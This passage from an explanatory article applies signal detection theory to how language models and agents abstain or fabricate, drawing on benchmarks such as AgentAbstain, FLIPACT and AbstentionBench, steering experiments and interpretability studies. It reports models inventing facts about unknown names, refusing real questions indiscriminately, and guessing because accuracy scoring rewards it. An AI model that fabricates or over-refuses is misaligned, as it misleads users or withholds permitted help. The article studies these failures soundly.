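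Reasoning models did not have a clear advantage in either test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B fabricated meanings for 67.0% of the invented terms, compared with 13.7% for Qwen 3 32B and 35.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also fabricated answers to 68% of the impossible programming requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. The models' training differs in other ways too, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

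GPT-OSS 20B allows a closer comparison because it has several reasoning settings. Raising the setting from low to medium reduced its fabrication rate from 54.8% to 41.0% on the meaning of invented terms, and from 55.0% to 30.5% on their dates. However, these rates cover only finished replies, and at medium the model finished 80% of its replies about meaning and 51% of those about dates. If every unfinished reply had ended in a fabrication, the medium rates would have been 52.5% for meaning, almost as high as at low, and 64.5% for dates, higher than at low.

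Specialised training also had mixed results. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B fabricated 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral 7B fabricated more than the general model it came from (76.0% versus 66.8%), and so did the legal model SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (89.7% versus 63.8%). Jung and Gonen did not test these models on real terms, so MedGemma may have fabricated less because it was better at recognising invented terms or because it was more reluctant to discuss medicine at all.

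### Sensitivity and response bias in agents

*AgentAbstain* matches the two kinds of item most closely, though it tests actions instead of invented names. The models it tests, called agents, use software tools such as email and file storage. Each of its 263 pairs consists of a task that the agent should complete and a nearly identical one that it should not. The signal is a good reason not to act. In one task, the user asks for the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291. In the paired task, the user leaves out the booking number and the inbox contains several boarding passes, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

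The paper's main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. The test covers 17 models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), all of which now have successors. The d′ and c columns below are rough calculations from the published pass rates, not the paper's own signal detection estimates. They count every failure on a task the agent should complete as a false alarm.

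| Model | Passes when it should act | Passes when it should abstain | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 1.71 | +0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 1.53 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 1.43 | +0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 65.6% | 49.7% | 1.26 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | 1.18 | +0.07 |
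| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82.4% | 52.1% | 41.4% | 0.98 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 1.22 | +0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% | 0.94 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 0.77 | +0.53 |

Some of those failures are not abstentions. An agent may try to complete a task and call the wrong tool, which inflates the false-alarm rate. An agent that stops without explaining why isn't counted as abstaining, which deflates the hit rate. Both effects lower d′. The standard error of each d′ is about 0.11 to 0.14, so small differences in the table mean little.

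Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie on paired accuracy, but Gemini more often completes the tasks it should, while Claude more often abstains when it should. Only Gemini handled both tasks correctly in 35 pairs, and only Claude did in 36.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash show how response bias affects the ranking. GPT-5 is sixth of the 17 models by paired accuracy and Gemini 3 Flash is fourteenth, but their d′ values are nearly equal. For a given d′, paired accuracy is highest when the threshold is near the midpoint, as GPT-5's is. Gemini 3 Flash is strongly biased towards acting, so it passes nearly all the tasks that it should complete and fails more than half of the others. Moving its threshold might close most of the 10-point gap in paired accuracy.

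### Do the models differ only in eagerness to act?

If all the models had the same sensitivity and differed only in threshold, those that passed more tasks by acting would pass fewer by abstaining. *AgentAbstain* reports the correlation between the two pass rates in each of eight task categories. It is clearly negative in three: ambiguous instructions (−0.62), failure of a necessary tool (−0.54) and missing information (−0.52). In the other five it is not statistically significant, and the median across all eight is only −0.16. Differences in threshold therefore seem to explain a good part of the variation between models in some categories, but not the overall pattern.

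The rough d′ values support the same conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro passes more tasks of both kinds than GPT-4o, which a change of threshold alone could not produce. The difference in d′, 0.94, is about five times its standard error. Better tool use could explain part of this difference, but not Gemini's higher pass rate on tasks where it should abstain.

Commercial and open models also appear to differ in sensitivity, but much of the difference reflects whether the agent explained itself. The two groups pass almost the same proportion of tasks that call for acting (81.2% for commercial models and 79.6% for open ones), but commercial models pass more of those that call for abstaining (62.4% against 53.1%). In runs where they should have abstained, open models stopped silently 21.7% of the time and commercial models 15.8%. Open models neither held back nor objected in 22.4% of runs and commercial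 models in 18.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A model's results also vary between runs. *AgentAbstain* ran the test on GPT-5.5 two more times, and the result changed at least once on 16.2% of the tasks where the model should abstain, although paired accuracy stayed between 52.6% and 55.1%. An average over hundreds of tasks is therefore much more reliable than one example of a model acting when it should have abstained.

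### Changes across generations

The paper also compares older and newer models in four families. The pass rate on tasks where the agent should abstain rose by 13 percentage points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family. In the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, newer models passed more tasks by acting and fewer by abstaining.

The rough values suggest that most families changed mainly in threshold. From the first to the last model in each family, c moved by more than twice its standard error. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lean further towards acting than their predecessors, while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lean less towards acting than theirs. Only the Gemini family's d′ rose by more than twice its standard error, from 1.22 to 1.71.

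The Claude and Gemini comparisons mix generation with size, because Haiku and Flash are smaller, faster models than Opus and Pro. The GPT-5 series avoids this problem, but its rough d′ falls from 1.18 for GPT-5 to 0.95 for GPT-5.1, then rises to 1.43 for GPT-5.5. Better tool use may explain some of the rise in tasks completed, and would also make the newest model seem more inclined to act. It would not explain why GPT-5.5 abstained correctly on 61.1% of the tasks that called for it, down from 69.8% for GPT-5.

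## Telling a change in sensitivity from a change in bias

Suppose a developer gives a model a new system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every conversation) or trains it further, and its fabrication rate falls from 30% to 10%. The model may have become better at recognising invented names, or it may only be abstaining more often. To find out which, the tester has to check how the false-alarm rate changed. The table shows one starting point and three results with the same fabrication rate.

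| | Abstains on invented names | Abstains on real names | Fabrication rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 10% | 30% | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| After: lower threshold | 90% | 30% | 10% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After: better recognition | 90% | 10% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After: indiscriminate refusal | 90% | 70% | 10% | 0.76 | −0.90 |

In the last row, the model refuses two-thirds of the questions it used to answer, regardless of the name. This is worse than lowering the threshold, which adds refusals only for the names with the strongest evidence of being invented.

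### Plotting the two points

The tester asks the same questions before and after the change, uses the same grader, and plots each pair of rates as a point, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical one. If the two kinds of name have normal distributions of equal spread, the ROC curve through the first point is:

H = Φ(z(F) + d′)

If the second point is on this curve, a shift in the threshold is enough to explain the change. Sensitivity has risen if the point is above the curve and fallen if it is below. In the table, the curve through the starting point reaches a hit rate of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 30%, so a model that reaches 90% with a lower false-alarm rate has become more sensitive.

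Sampling error often makes it hard to tell whether sensitivity has changed. If the second point had a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ would have risen by 0.32. With 200 names of each kind, the standard error of that difference is about 0.22 if the two runs are independent, so the rise could be due to chance. The tester would need nearly 400 names of each kind for a rise of 0.32 to be twice its standard error. A paired bootstrap, which keeps each name's two replies together, usually gives a narrower confidence interval.

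A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. To claim that sensitivity stayed the same, the tester should decide in advance how big a change would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the change is within that limit. Statisticians call this an equivalence test.

Many real changes affect both sensitivity and bias. In Zong and colleagues' study of prompts, where the signal is a wrong answer, GPT-5 mini's Youden's J rose from 0.345 with the simple "I don't know" prompt to 0.444 with the full I-CALM prompt. These results convert to a rise in c from −0.62 to +0.26 and a smaller rise in d′ from 1.08 to 1.22. If d′ had stayed at 1.08, the change in threshold alone would have raised J to about 0.40, so it accounts for roughly half of the gain.

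### Confidence ratings and unequal spread

To check whether the two distributions have equal spread, the tester needs graded replies. For example, if the model rates each name on a six-point scale from "certainly real" to "certainly invented", the five possible cut-offs give five points on the ROC curve.

The tester then applies the z transform to both rates at each point. If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope is the spread of the evidence for real names divided by the spread for invented names, so a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more among the invented names. The hypothetical bacteria ratings from earlier have a slope of almost exactly 1. In an actual test, the slope could well be above 1 if the real names ranged from world-famous to barely recorded, because the evidence would then vary more among them.

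The next table shows how far d′ can drift with the threshold when the spreads differ. The means are two units apart, the invented names have a standard deviation of 1 and the real names have one of 1.5, so the slope is 1.5:

| How readily the model abstains | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom | 30.9% | 4.8% | 1.17 | 1.57 |
| Moderately | 69.1% | 15.9% | 1.50 | 1.57 |
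| Readily | 93.3% | 36.9% | 1.83 | 1.57 |

A prompt that moved this model from the second row to the third would raise d′ by 0.33, and a tester relying on d′ would report better recognition when recognition had not changed. With a slope below 1, the same move would lower d′, and the tester would wrongly report worse recognition.

The last column uses d_a, which replaces d′ when the slope clearly differs from 1. It is the distance between the two means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. If s is the slope:

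**d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]**

When s is 1, d_a equals d′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead of z(F). That version is correct only if s is the signal's spread divided by the noise's spread, which is the reciprocal of the paper's definition.

Fitting a line through the points by eye or by ordinary regression is a useful first check, but the points aren't independent, because each includes all the replies counted at stricter cut-offs. Using maximum likelihood to fit the model to the number of replies in each rating category avoids this problem. A tester who has only yes-or-no labels can't estimate s and has to use d′, but should be wary of a small change in d′ that accompanies a large change in c.

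The curve from the ratings shows the hit and false-alarm rates the model would have if it abstained on every name above a given rating. The model's actual abstentions may depend on something else, such as the style its developers trained it to use. The tester can check by plotting the model's actual hit rate and false-alarm rate as a point and seeing whether it lies on the curve.

### Temperature and instruction tuning

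A model's temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely words. Raising it makes word probabilities more equal without changing the scores they come from, so it might change only the threshold. Cacioli tested this idea on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They were Mistral 7B Instruct and two versions of Llama 3 8B, one of them a base model without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers.

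This study's two classes were correct and incorrect answers, rather than real and invented names, and Cacioli treats a correct answer as the signal. The evidence was the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to its own answer, which Cacioli divided into 20 bands to give the points of an ROC curve. The models never had to decide whether to withhold an answer, so c describes their general level of confidence rather than a policy on abstaining. The values of c below have the opposite sign from the paper's, so that a positive value still means leaning towards answering.

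Raising the temperature from the lowest setting to the highest lowered c in every model, from as high as 2.88 to as low as about 1.4. It also increased the area under the ROC curve by 0.07 to 0.15, although the models' answers got worse. On one set of questions, the base model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the larger area to higher temperatures spreading out the log-probabilities, not to better knowledge.

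Temperature also changes the answers themselves, and so changes which trials belong to each class. A test with invented names avoids this problem because a name stays invented whatever the model replies.

Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama models at a temperature of 1 suggests that instruction tuning mainly moves the threshold. The difference was only 0.055 in d_a but 0.480 in c, with the instruction-tuned model leaning further towards accepting its own answers. Other measures in the same study disagree:

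| | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| d_a | 1.45 | 1.39 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.836 | 0.773 |
| Correct when choosing among four answers | 80.4% | 97.5% |
| c, with the sign reversed | +1.92 | +2.40 |

A d_a of 1.39 would correspond to an area of 0.84 if the normal curves fitted well, so the fit is poor for the instruction-tuned model. When the two models' areas are converted to the d_a scale, the base model is higher by about 0.32. The instruction-tuned model does much better on the four-option test, but that test measures the ability to pick an answer, and instruction tuning may just help a model follow the format. Only one of the three measures supports the claim that sensitivity hardly changed.

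Mistral's results have the same problem. Its d_a is higher than Llama 3 Instruct's (1.97 against 1.39), but its area under the curve is lower (0.713 against 0.773). Changing how the log-probabilities are divided into bands altered Mistral's d_a by an average of 0.45.

Scoring mistakes add to the uncertainty. In a hand check of 1,200 judgements, the automatic scorer had missed 30.1% of correct answers, often because the model's answer was wordy or the list of accepted answers was incomplete. Cacioli argues that this lowers all the sensitivities without changing their order, since the same questions produce similarly wordy answers at every temperature. That is plausible for one model at different temperatures, but a base model and an instruction-tuned one may differ in wordiness.

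The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. At a temperature of 1, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, compared with about 0.8 in studies of human recognition memory. A slope below 1 means that log-probabilities vary more among correct answers than among wrong ones, perhaps because a correct answer can come from a well-learned fact or a barely remembered one. Treating wrong answers as the signal would invert the slopes, giving a range of 1.19 to 1.85. A separate maximum-likelihood estimate of the ratio of the two spreads was above 1 for the base model, which by the paper's definition would mean that wrong answers vary more. The evidence that the spreads differ is good, but it is less certain which is larger for the base model.

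A system prompt that urged caution lowered sensitivity (d_a) by 0.11 to 0.25 and barely changed the criterion (c), although Llama 3 Instruct refused 10.6% of the questions and Mistral refused 8.0%. Cacioli suggests that the prompt disrupted the models' processing.

### System prompts and refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals tests a much wider range of prompts. The signal is an unsafe request, and a lower c means the model is more willing to refuse, just as a lower c means it is more willing to abstain in studies of abstention. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification and relying on evidence. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version and a third version that also told the model what to do when unsure.

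The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. For a model with a d′ of 2.37, roughly the average, switching from the answering prompts to the refusing prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%.

More specific instructions also moved the threshold. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for those with a fallback rule, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Telling a model exactly when to refuse made it refuse more often, but did not clearly make it better at identifying which requests to refuse.

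The comparison between priorities is less clear. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, the priority accounted for 29% in c but 8% in d′. This is partly because d′ has twice the standard error of c, so an effect of the same size accounts for a smaller share of its variation. The largest difference in d′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth report is 0.21 standard deviations (2.46 for answering and 2.25 for relying on evidence), which is close to the 0.25 in c. The stronger evidence that the priority mainly affects the threshold is that its effect on c was consistent across models, while its effect on d′ varied in direction.

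Some of the variation in d′ may also come from the scoring. A reply that asked for clarification counted as not refusing, even when the request was unsafe. Prompts that encouraged clarification had one of the lowest values of d′ (2.28). In a test with invented names, a request for context should count as an abstention, so a prompt that encourages clarification might have a different effect there.

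The study's ROC curves add no separate evidence, because Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated them from each model's average d′. Their main result did hold when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

### Moving the threshold on purpose

It is safe to compare c before and after a change if the items stay the same, but not between tests, because different items move the midpoint, as common and rare names do. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* tries to solve this with FLIPACT, a test of 1,880 questions about whether to take a physical action, each with an evidence score on a common scale.

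One question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is wise. A simple rule scores how much closer the action brings the room to normal, from −3 to +3. The humidifier gets +2 in the very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The slope of a curve fitted to a model's "Yes" answers across these scores measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve reaches 50% measures the threshold. A threshold above zero means the model is reluctant to act.

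Among the models with reliable estimates, drawn from 44 open models, sensitivity on FLIPACT agreed with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act. Thresholds on FLIPACT were less consistent with c on those tests. The correlation was −0.01 on When2Call, which tests whether a model calls a software tool when it should, and near zero on two others. It was clearer on the fourth but depended on three models. A model with a high threshold on one list of names therefore may not have a high threshold on another.

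The crossing point on FLIPACT's scale is almost exactly proportional to c divided by d′, so a model that becomes more sensitive will appear to have a threshold nearer zero even if c stays the same. For 9 of the 21 models with the most reliable thresholds, the proportion of "Yes" answers did not reach 50% at any score, so the crossing point comes from the fitted curve rather than observed answers.

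The researchers also tried to move the threshold directly. One method, steering, adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it generates a reply. They took the pattern from the difference between a model's own "Yes" and "No" answers on FLIPACT, then tested it on When2Call. Steering raised the share of cases where Mistral-Small-24B called a tool from 37% to 55% and moved its c from −0.39 to +0.13 (positive c means leaning towards acting here, the reverse of the paper's sign). The effect was small in other models. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 passed both checks for whether the effect was specific to that pattern.

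The researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so the steering results aren't strong evidence that the threshold can move without changing d′. They tested the idea further with distillation, training each of four models to imitate the answers of its own steered copy and then removing the steering.

| Model | Slope before | Slope after | Crossing point before | Crossing point after |
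|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

All four models became readier to act, and none had a statistically significant change in sensitivity. An equivalence test ruled out changes in slope of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma, but was inconclusive for the other two. Gemma's slope could still have changed by up to a third of its original value. The results on other tests are more convincing. The area under the ROC curve changed by less than 0.02 for every model, while the criterion c moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers could score.

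Part of the shift was a preference for the word "Yes". Most of the shift on FLIPACT reversed when the questions asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant acting. For two models, however, distillation also moved c on tests without yes-or-no answers, and it did so more than training them only to favour "Yes".

When a test asks whether a named thing exists, a model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" can shift c. A tester can ask both "Is this real?" and "Is this made up?" about each name and calculate c for each wording, counting "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second as abstentions. If the preference raises c for one wording and lowers it by the same amount for the other, averaging the two values removes its effect.

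Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity. Accuracy on new FLIPACT questions rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, and the slope rose in all four models. The crossing point also moved close to zero. But sensitivity on other tests did not improve consistently, and the changes were no larger than after training on shuffled answers. A developer who trains a model on one kind of invented name therefore needs to test it on names made by a different method, since the model may have learned only to recognise the first kind.

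### Familiarity signals inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for the evidence that signal detection theory assumes. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

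Across all four types of entity, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In published examples, an "unknown" feature is active for two invented names, "Michael Joordan" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". But the entities in the main experiment came from Wikidata, a database of real things, so even the unknown ones were real. The features therefore track whether a name is familiar to the model, not whether the thing exists.

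The features also influence abstention. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the feature's influence, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, though it led the model to make up facts about a nonexistent player named Wilson Brown. They had found these features in the base model, which suggests that chat training used an existing familiarity signal.

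Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that leads the model to decline is active by default, and features for known entities suppress it. Claude therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The model can also fabricate an answer without intervention if it recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. This may help explain why Fan and colleagues found more false answers about niche items than about invented ones.

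This account fits signal detection theory well. Lack of familiarity would be the evidence that a name is invented, and the strength of the default refusal would set the threshold. Training could then reduce fabrication by strengthening the default, which would move the threshold, or by making familiarity a better guide to what the model knows, which would raise sensitivity. But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full paper behind Anthropic's account, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) warn that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They study a simplified replacement for the model and offer their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is general.

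Neither study shows that the evidence lies on a single scale. Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities if the model got some facts about them right but too few for them to count as known. Those cases belong in the middle of the scale, where the two distributions should overlap, and leaving them out may make the features look more all-or-nothing than they are. They also found a different feature, related to uncertainty, in an older Gemma chat model. It partly separated correct answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, so familiarity with a name and confidence in a particular answer may be separate signals.

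Signal detection theory could still apply to a model that uses several signals, because the model could combine them into one total before it replies. The theory would be harder to apply if the way the model combined them changed with the prompt or the type of name, because the order of the names on the scale would also change, and no single ROC curve would describe the model.

Steering experiments can't separate a change in sensitivity from a change in bias. Strengthening an "unknown" feature by the same amount for every name adds the same evidence that each name is unknown, which has the same effect on hits and false alarms as lowering the threshold for declining. In Gemma, strengthening that feature also weakened attention to the name in later parts of the model, which use that attention to retrieve facts. Steering may therefore impair the model's recall as well as make it more likely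 to decline.

A more direct test would measure the familiarity features for names ranging from common to rare to invented, and compare them with the model's replies. If evidence comes in degrees, abstention should become steadily more likely as familiarity falls, and real and invented names with equal familiarity should produce equal rates of abstention. FLIPACT gives one reason to doubt that the relationship will be smooth, because its models' answers changed sharply around one point on the evidence scale and hardly at all on either side of it. However, that scale describes the physical situation, not the evidence inside the model.

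## How the share of invented names and the cost of errors affect scores

The tester chooses what share (p) of the names in a test are invented. Although p is a property of the test and not of the model, it changes several of the scores that researchers report most often. p and the harm that each kind of error does together determine where a model's threshold should be.

### Scores that depend on the share

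The hit rate is calculated only from invented names and the false-alarm rate only from real ones, so neither depends on how many names of the other kind are on the test. If a tester adds 1,000 real names to the test of model A, the model will still abstain on about 90% of the invented names and 30% of the real ones, so its d′ and c will stay at about 1.81 and −0.38. This holds only if the added names are of the same kinds as the old ones and the model treats each name the same way regardless of the other names on the test.

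The share of invented names affects sampling error. With 40 invented names and 360 real ones, the standard error of A's d′ is 0.28, compared with 0.15 for 200 of each, because 40 names give only a rough estimate of the hit rate.

Accuracy, the proportion of names that the model handles correctly, combines the two lists:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

Precision is the proportion of the model's abstentions that fall on invented names:

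precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall. All three scores change with p, even though models A and B behave identically in every row of this table:

| Share of invented names | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 72% | 96% | 98% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
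| 50% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 88% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 72% | 88% | 25% | 44% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 70% | 90% | 3% | 7% | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The models tie on accuracy when half the names are invented. When 90% are invented, model A leads by 16 percentage points, and when 10% are, model B leads by the same margin. A tester could therefore make either model look better by changing only the share of invented names.

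When the share of invented names is very high or very low, a useless model can score higher than both. A model that always abstains gets an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.95 when 90% of the names are invented, and one that always answers gets an accuracy of 90% when 10% are invented.

Precision matters to users because it is the chance that a thing does not exist when the model declines to describe it. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 names that users ask about are invented. Model A abstains on 90 of those, but also on 2,970 of the 9,900 real ones, so only 3% of its abstentions concern invented names. A user who had read that its precision was 75%, based on a test with equal numbers of invented and real names, would trust those abstentions far too much.

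Another drawback of F1 is that it does not count correct answers about real names. In the 50% row, A's F1 is higher than B's. If the tester instead treats real names as the signal and answering as the positive response, A's F1 becomes 0.78 and B's 0.82, which reverses the ranking. This relabelling does not change d′.

Anyone who has H and F can use the formulas above to calculate accuracy and precision for the share of invented names they expect in practice. Calculating H and F from a published accuracy or F1 requires the share of invented names in the test and at least one more score.

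### AbstentionBench

The share of unanswerable questions varies within AbstentionBench, a published test by Kirichenko and colleagues. Its datasets contain more than 35,000 such questions, including ones with no known answer, a false premise or missing context. In signal detection terms, an unanswerable question is the signal, and recall is the hit rate.

For three maths and science datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues added a copy of each answerable question without the context needed to solve it, so about half the questions are unanswerable. The share can differ in their other datasets, because they accepted any dataset in which abstention was the right response to at least some questions. In FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, a question counts as unanswerable if its answer has changed since the models' most recent knowledge cut-off. A later cut-off would therefore change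 the share even if the questions stayed the same.

Kirichenko and colleagues calculated precision and F1 but concentrate on recall, because precision was generally high. Recall is the better choice for comparing datasets, since it does not depend on the share. But high precision does not necessarily mean few needless abstentions, since it can also result from a large share of unanswerable questions. The false-alarm rate behind a given recall and precision is:

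F = H × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision]

For a model with a recall of 60% and a precision of 90%, this gives:

| Share of unanswerable questions | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 2.38 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 1.75 |
| 80% | 26.7% | 0.88 |

A reader who knows only the recall and precision cannot tell which of these three models was tested, but could if the false-alarm rate for each dataset were also reported.

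This limits what the main results can show. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. It hardly changed with size in Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. In two models from 2025 or earlier, further training for reasoning lowered recall by 24% on average. Those two models may have become worse at recognising unanswerable questions, or they may only have a lower threshold for answering. A lower threshold probably explains some of the drop, because the models often gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

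The relation between recall and correct answers also varied by dataset. Models that answered more questions correctly tended to have higher recall on maths problems with missing context, but lower recall on FreshQA. The FreshQA result is what one would expect if the more accurate models were also more likely to answer rather than abstain.

### The best threshold

The threshold that does least harm depends on both the share and the costs. Take a name for which the model has some amount of evidence. Abstaining does harm only if the name is real, and answering does harm only if it is invented. The model should therefore abstain when

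P(invented) × cost of a fabrication > P(real) × cost of a false alarm

where both probabilities take the evidence into account. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the name is invented equal p/(1 − p), the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how much more probable the evidence is for an invented name than for a real one. Substituting and rearranging gives the rule: abstain when

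**likelihood ratio > [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a fabrication)**

If the two kinds of name have normal distributions of equal spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at position x is d′ multiplied by x. The best threshold, c\*, is therefore the logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d′:

**c\* = ln{[(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a fabrication)} / d′**

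With unequal spreads, the likelihood ratio no longer rises steadily along the scale, and the best rule can require two cut-offs.

For a model with the sensitivity of A and B, 1.81, the formula gives:

| Share of invented names | Cost of a fabrication, relative to a false alarm | c\* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 10% | 1 | +1.22 | 38% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
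| 1% | 1 | +2.54 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 9 | +1.33 | 34% | 1.3% |

When one name in ten is invented and both kinds of error are equally harmful, a model with the best threshold abstains on only 38% of the invented names and fabricates on the other 62%. Its accuracy is 92%, compared with 90% for always answering and 88% for model B. A high fabrication rate therefore doesn't always mean that the threshold is badly placed. If a fabrication does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary abstention, the extra harm offsets the rarity of invented names, and the best threshold returns to the midpoint.

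Higher sensitivity reduces this conflict. If d′ is 3, 10% of the names are invented, and the two kinds of error have equal costs, the best policy is to abstain on 78% of the invented names and 1.3% of the real ones.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the costs for which an existing threshold is best. When 10% of the names are invented, model A's threshold is best if a fabrication is about 18 times as harmful as a needless abstention, and model B's is best if it is about 4.5 times as harmful. Model A is the better choice of the two if this ratio of harms is above 9, or above 99 when only 1% of the names are invented.

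### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models contain only questions that have correct answers, and award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps fabrication persist, because developers optimise their models for such tests. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer is treated as the signal, the cost of a miss in the formula for the best threshold is zero, so no amount of evidence justifies abstaining.

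Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth may give partial credit, but its grading guide might still rate an abstention below an answer that contains some fabrication. They conclude that adding more tests of hallucination will not be enough while the most influential tests penalise abstention. In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues likewise argue that accuracy-based evaluation rewards unwarranted guessing.

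Their 2025 proposal is to state a confidence target, t, in each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and announce one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a deduction of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require deductions of 1, 3 and 9 points. The paper prints 2 for the middle one, which would match a target of two-thirds. It also says in one place that a model should abstain when its confidence is above the target, where it must mean below.

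Other payoffs can be converted to a confidence target in the same way. Under the payoffs in Zong and colleagues' I-CALM prompt, which include 0.4 for abstaining, answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because an unstated penalty leaves developers to guess how cautious a model should be. With a stated target, one model can do best at every target by changing how readily it answers. They call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. Testing the same names under several targets would give several points on the ROC curve, and hits and false alarms should both rise with the target.

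Invented names fit this scheme well because no answer about them can be correct. If a model answered every question about a real name correctly, a target of 0.9 would penalize a fabrication nine times as heavily as a false alarm. In the table above, c\* is 0 at this ratio when the share of invented names is 10%.

Models also make mistakes about real names. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right about any real name. With a deduction of 9 points, it loses a point on average for each real name it answers, so it should abstain on all of them, even those it is certain are real. A tester who scores by existence would count each of these abstentions as a false alarm. A tester who adds penalties should therefore report both the points, which reflect wrong answers of every kind, and d′, which measures only how well the model separates invented names from real ones.

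### Old results with new penalties

Penalties for wrong answers can change how models rank even when their replies stay the same. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a September 2026 preprint by Ravikumar, re-scores published results for eight models on SimpleQA, a 2024 test of short factual questions. The last two columns give the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, and the percentage correct minus twice the percentage wrong.

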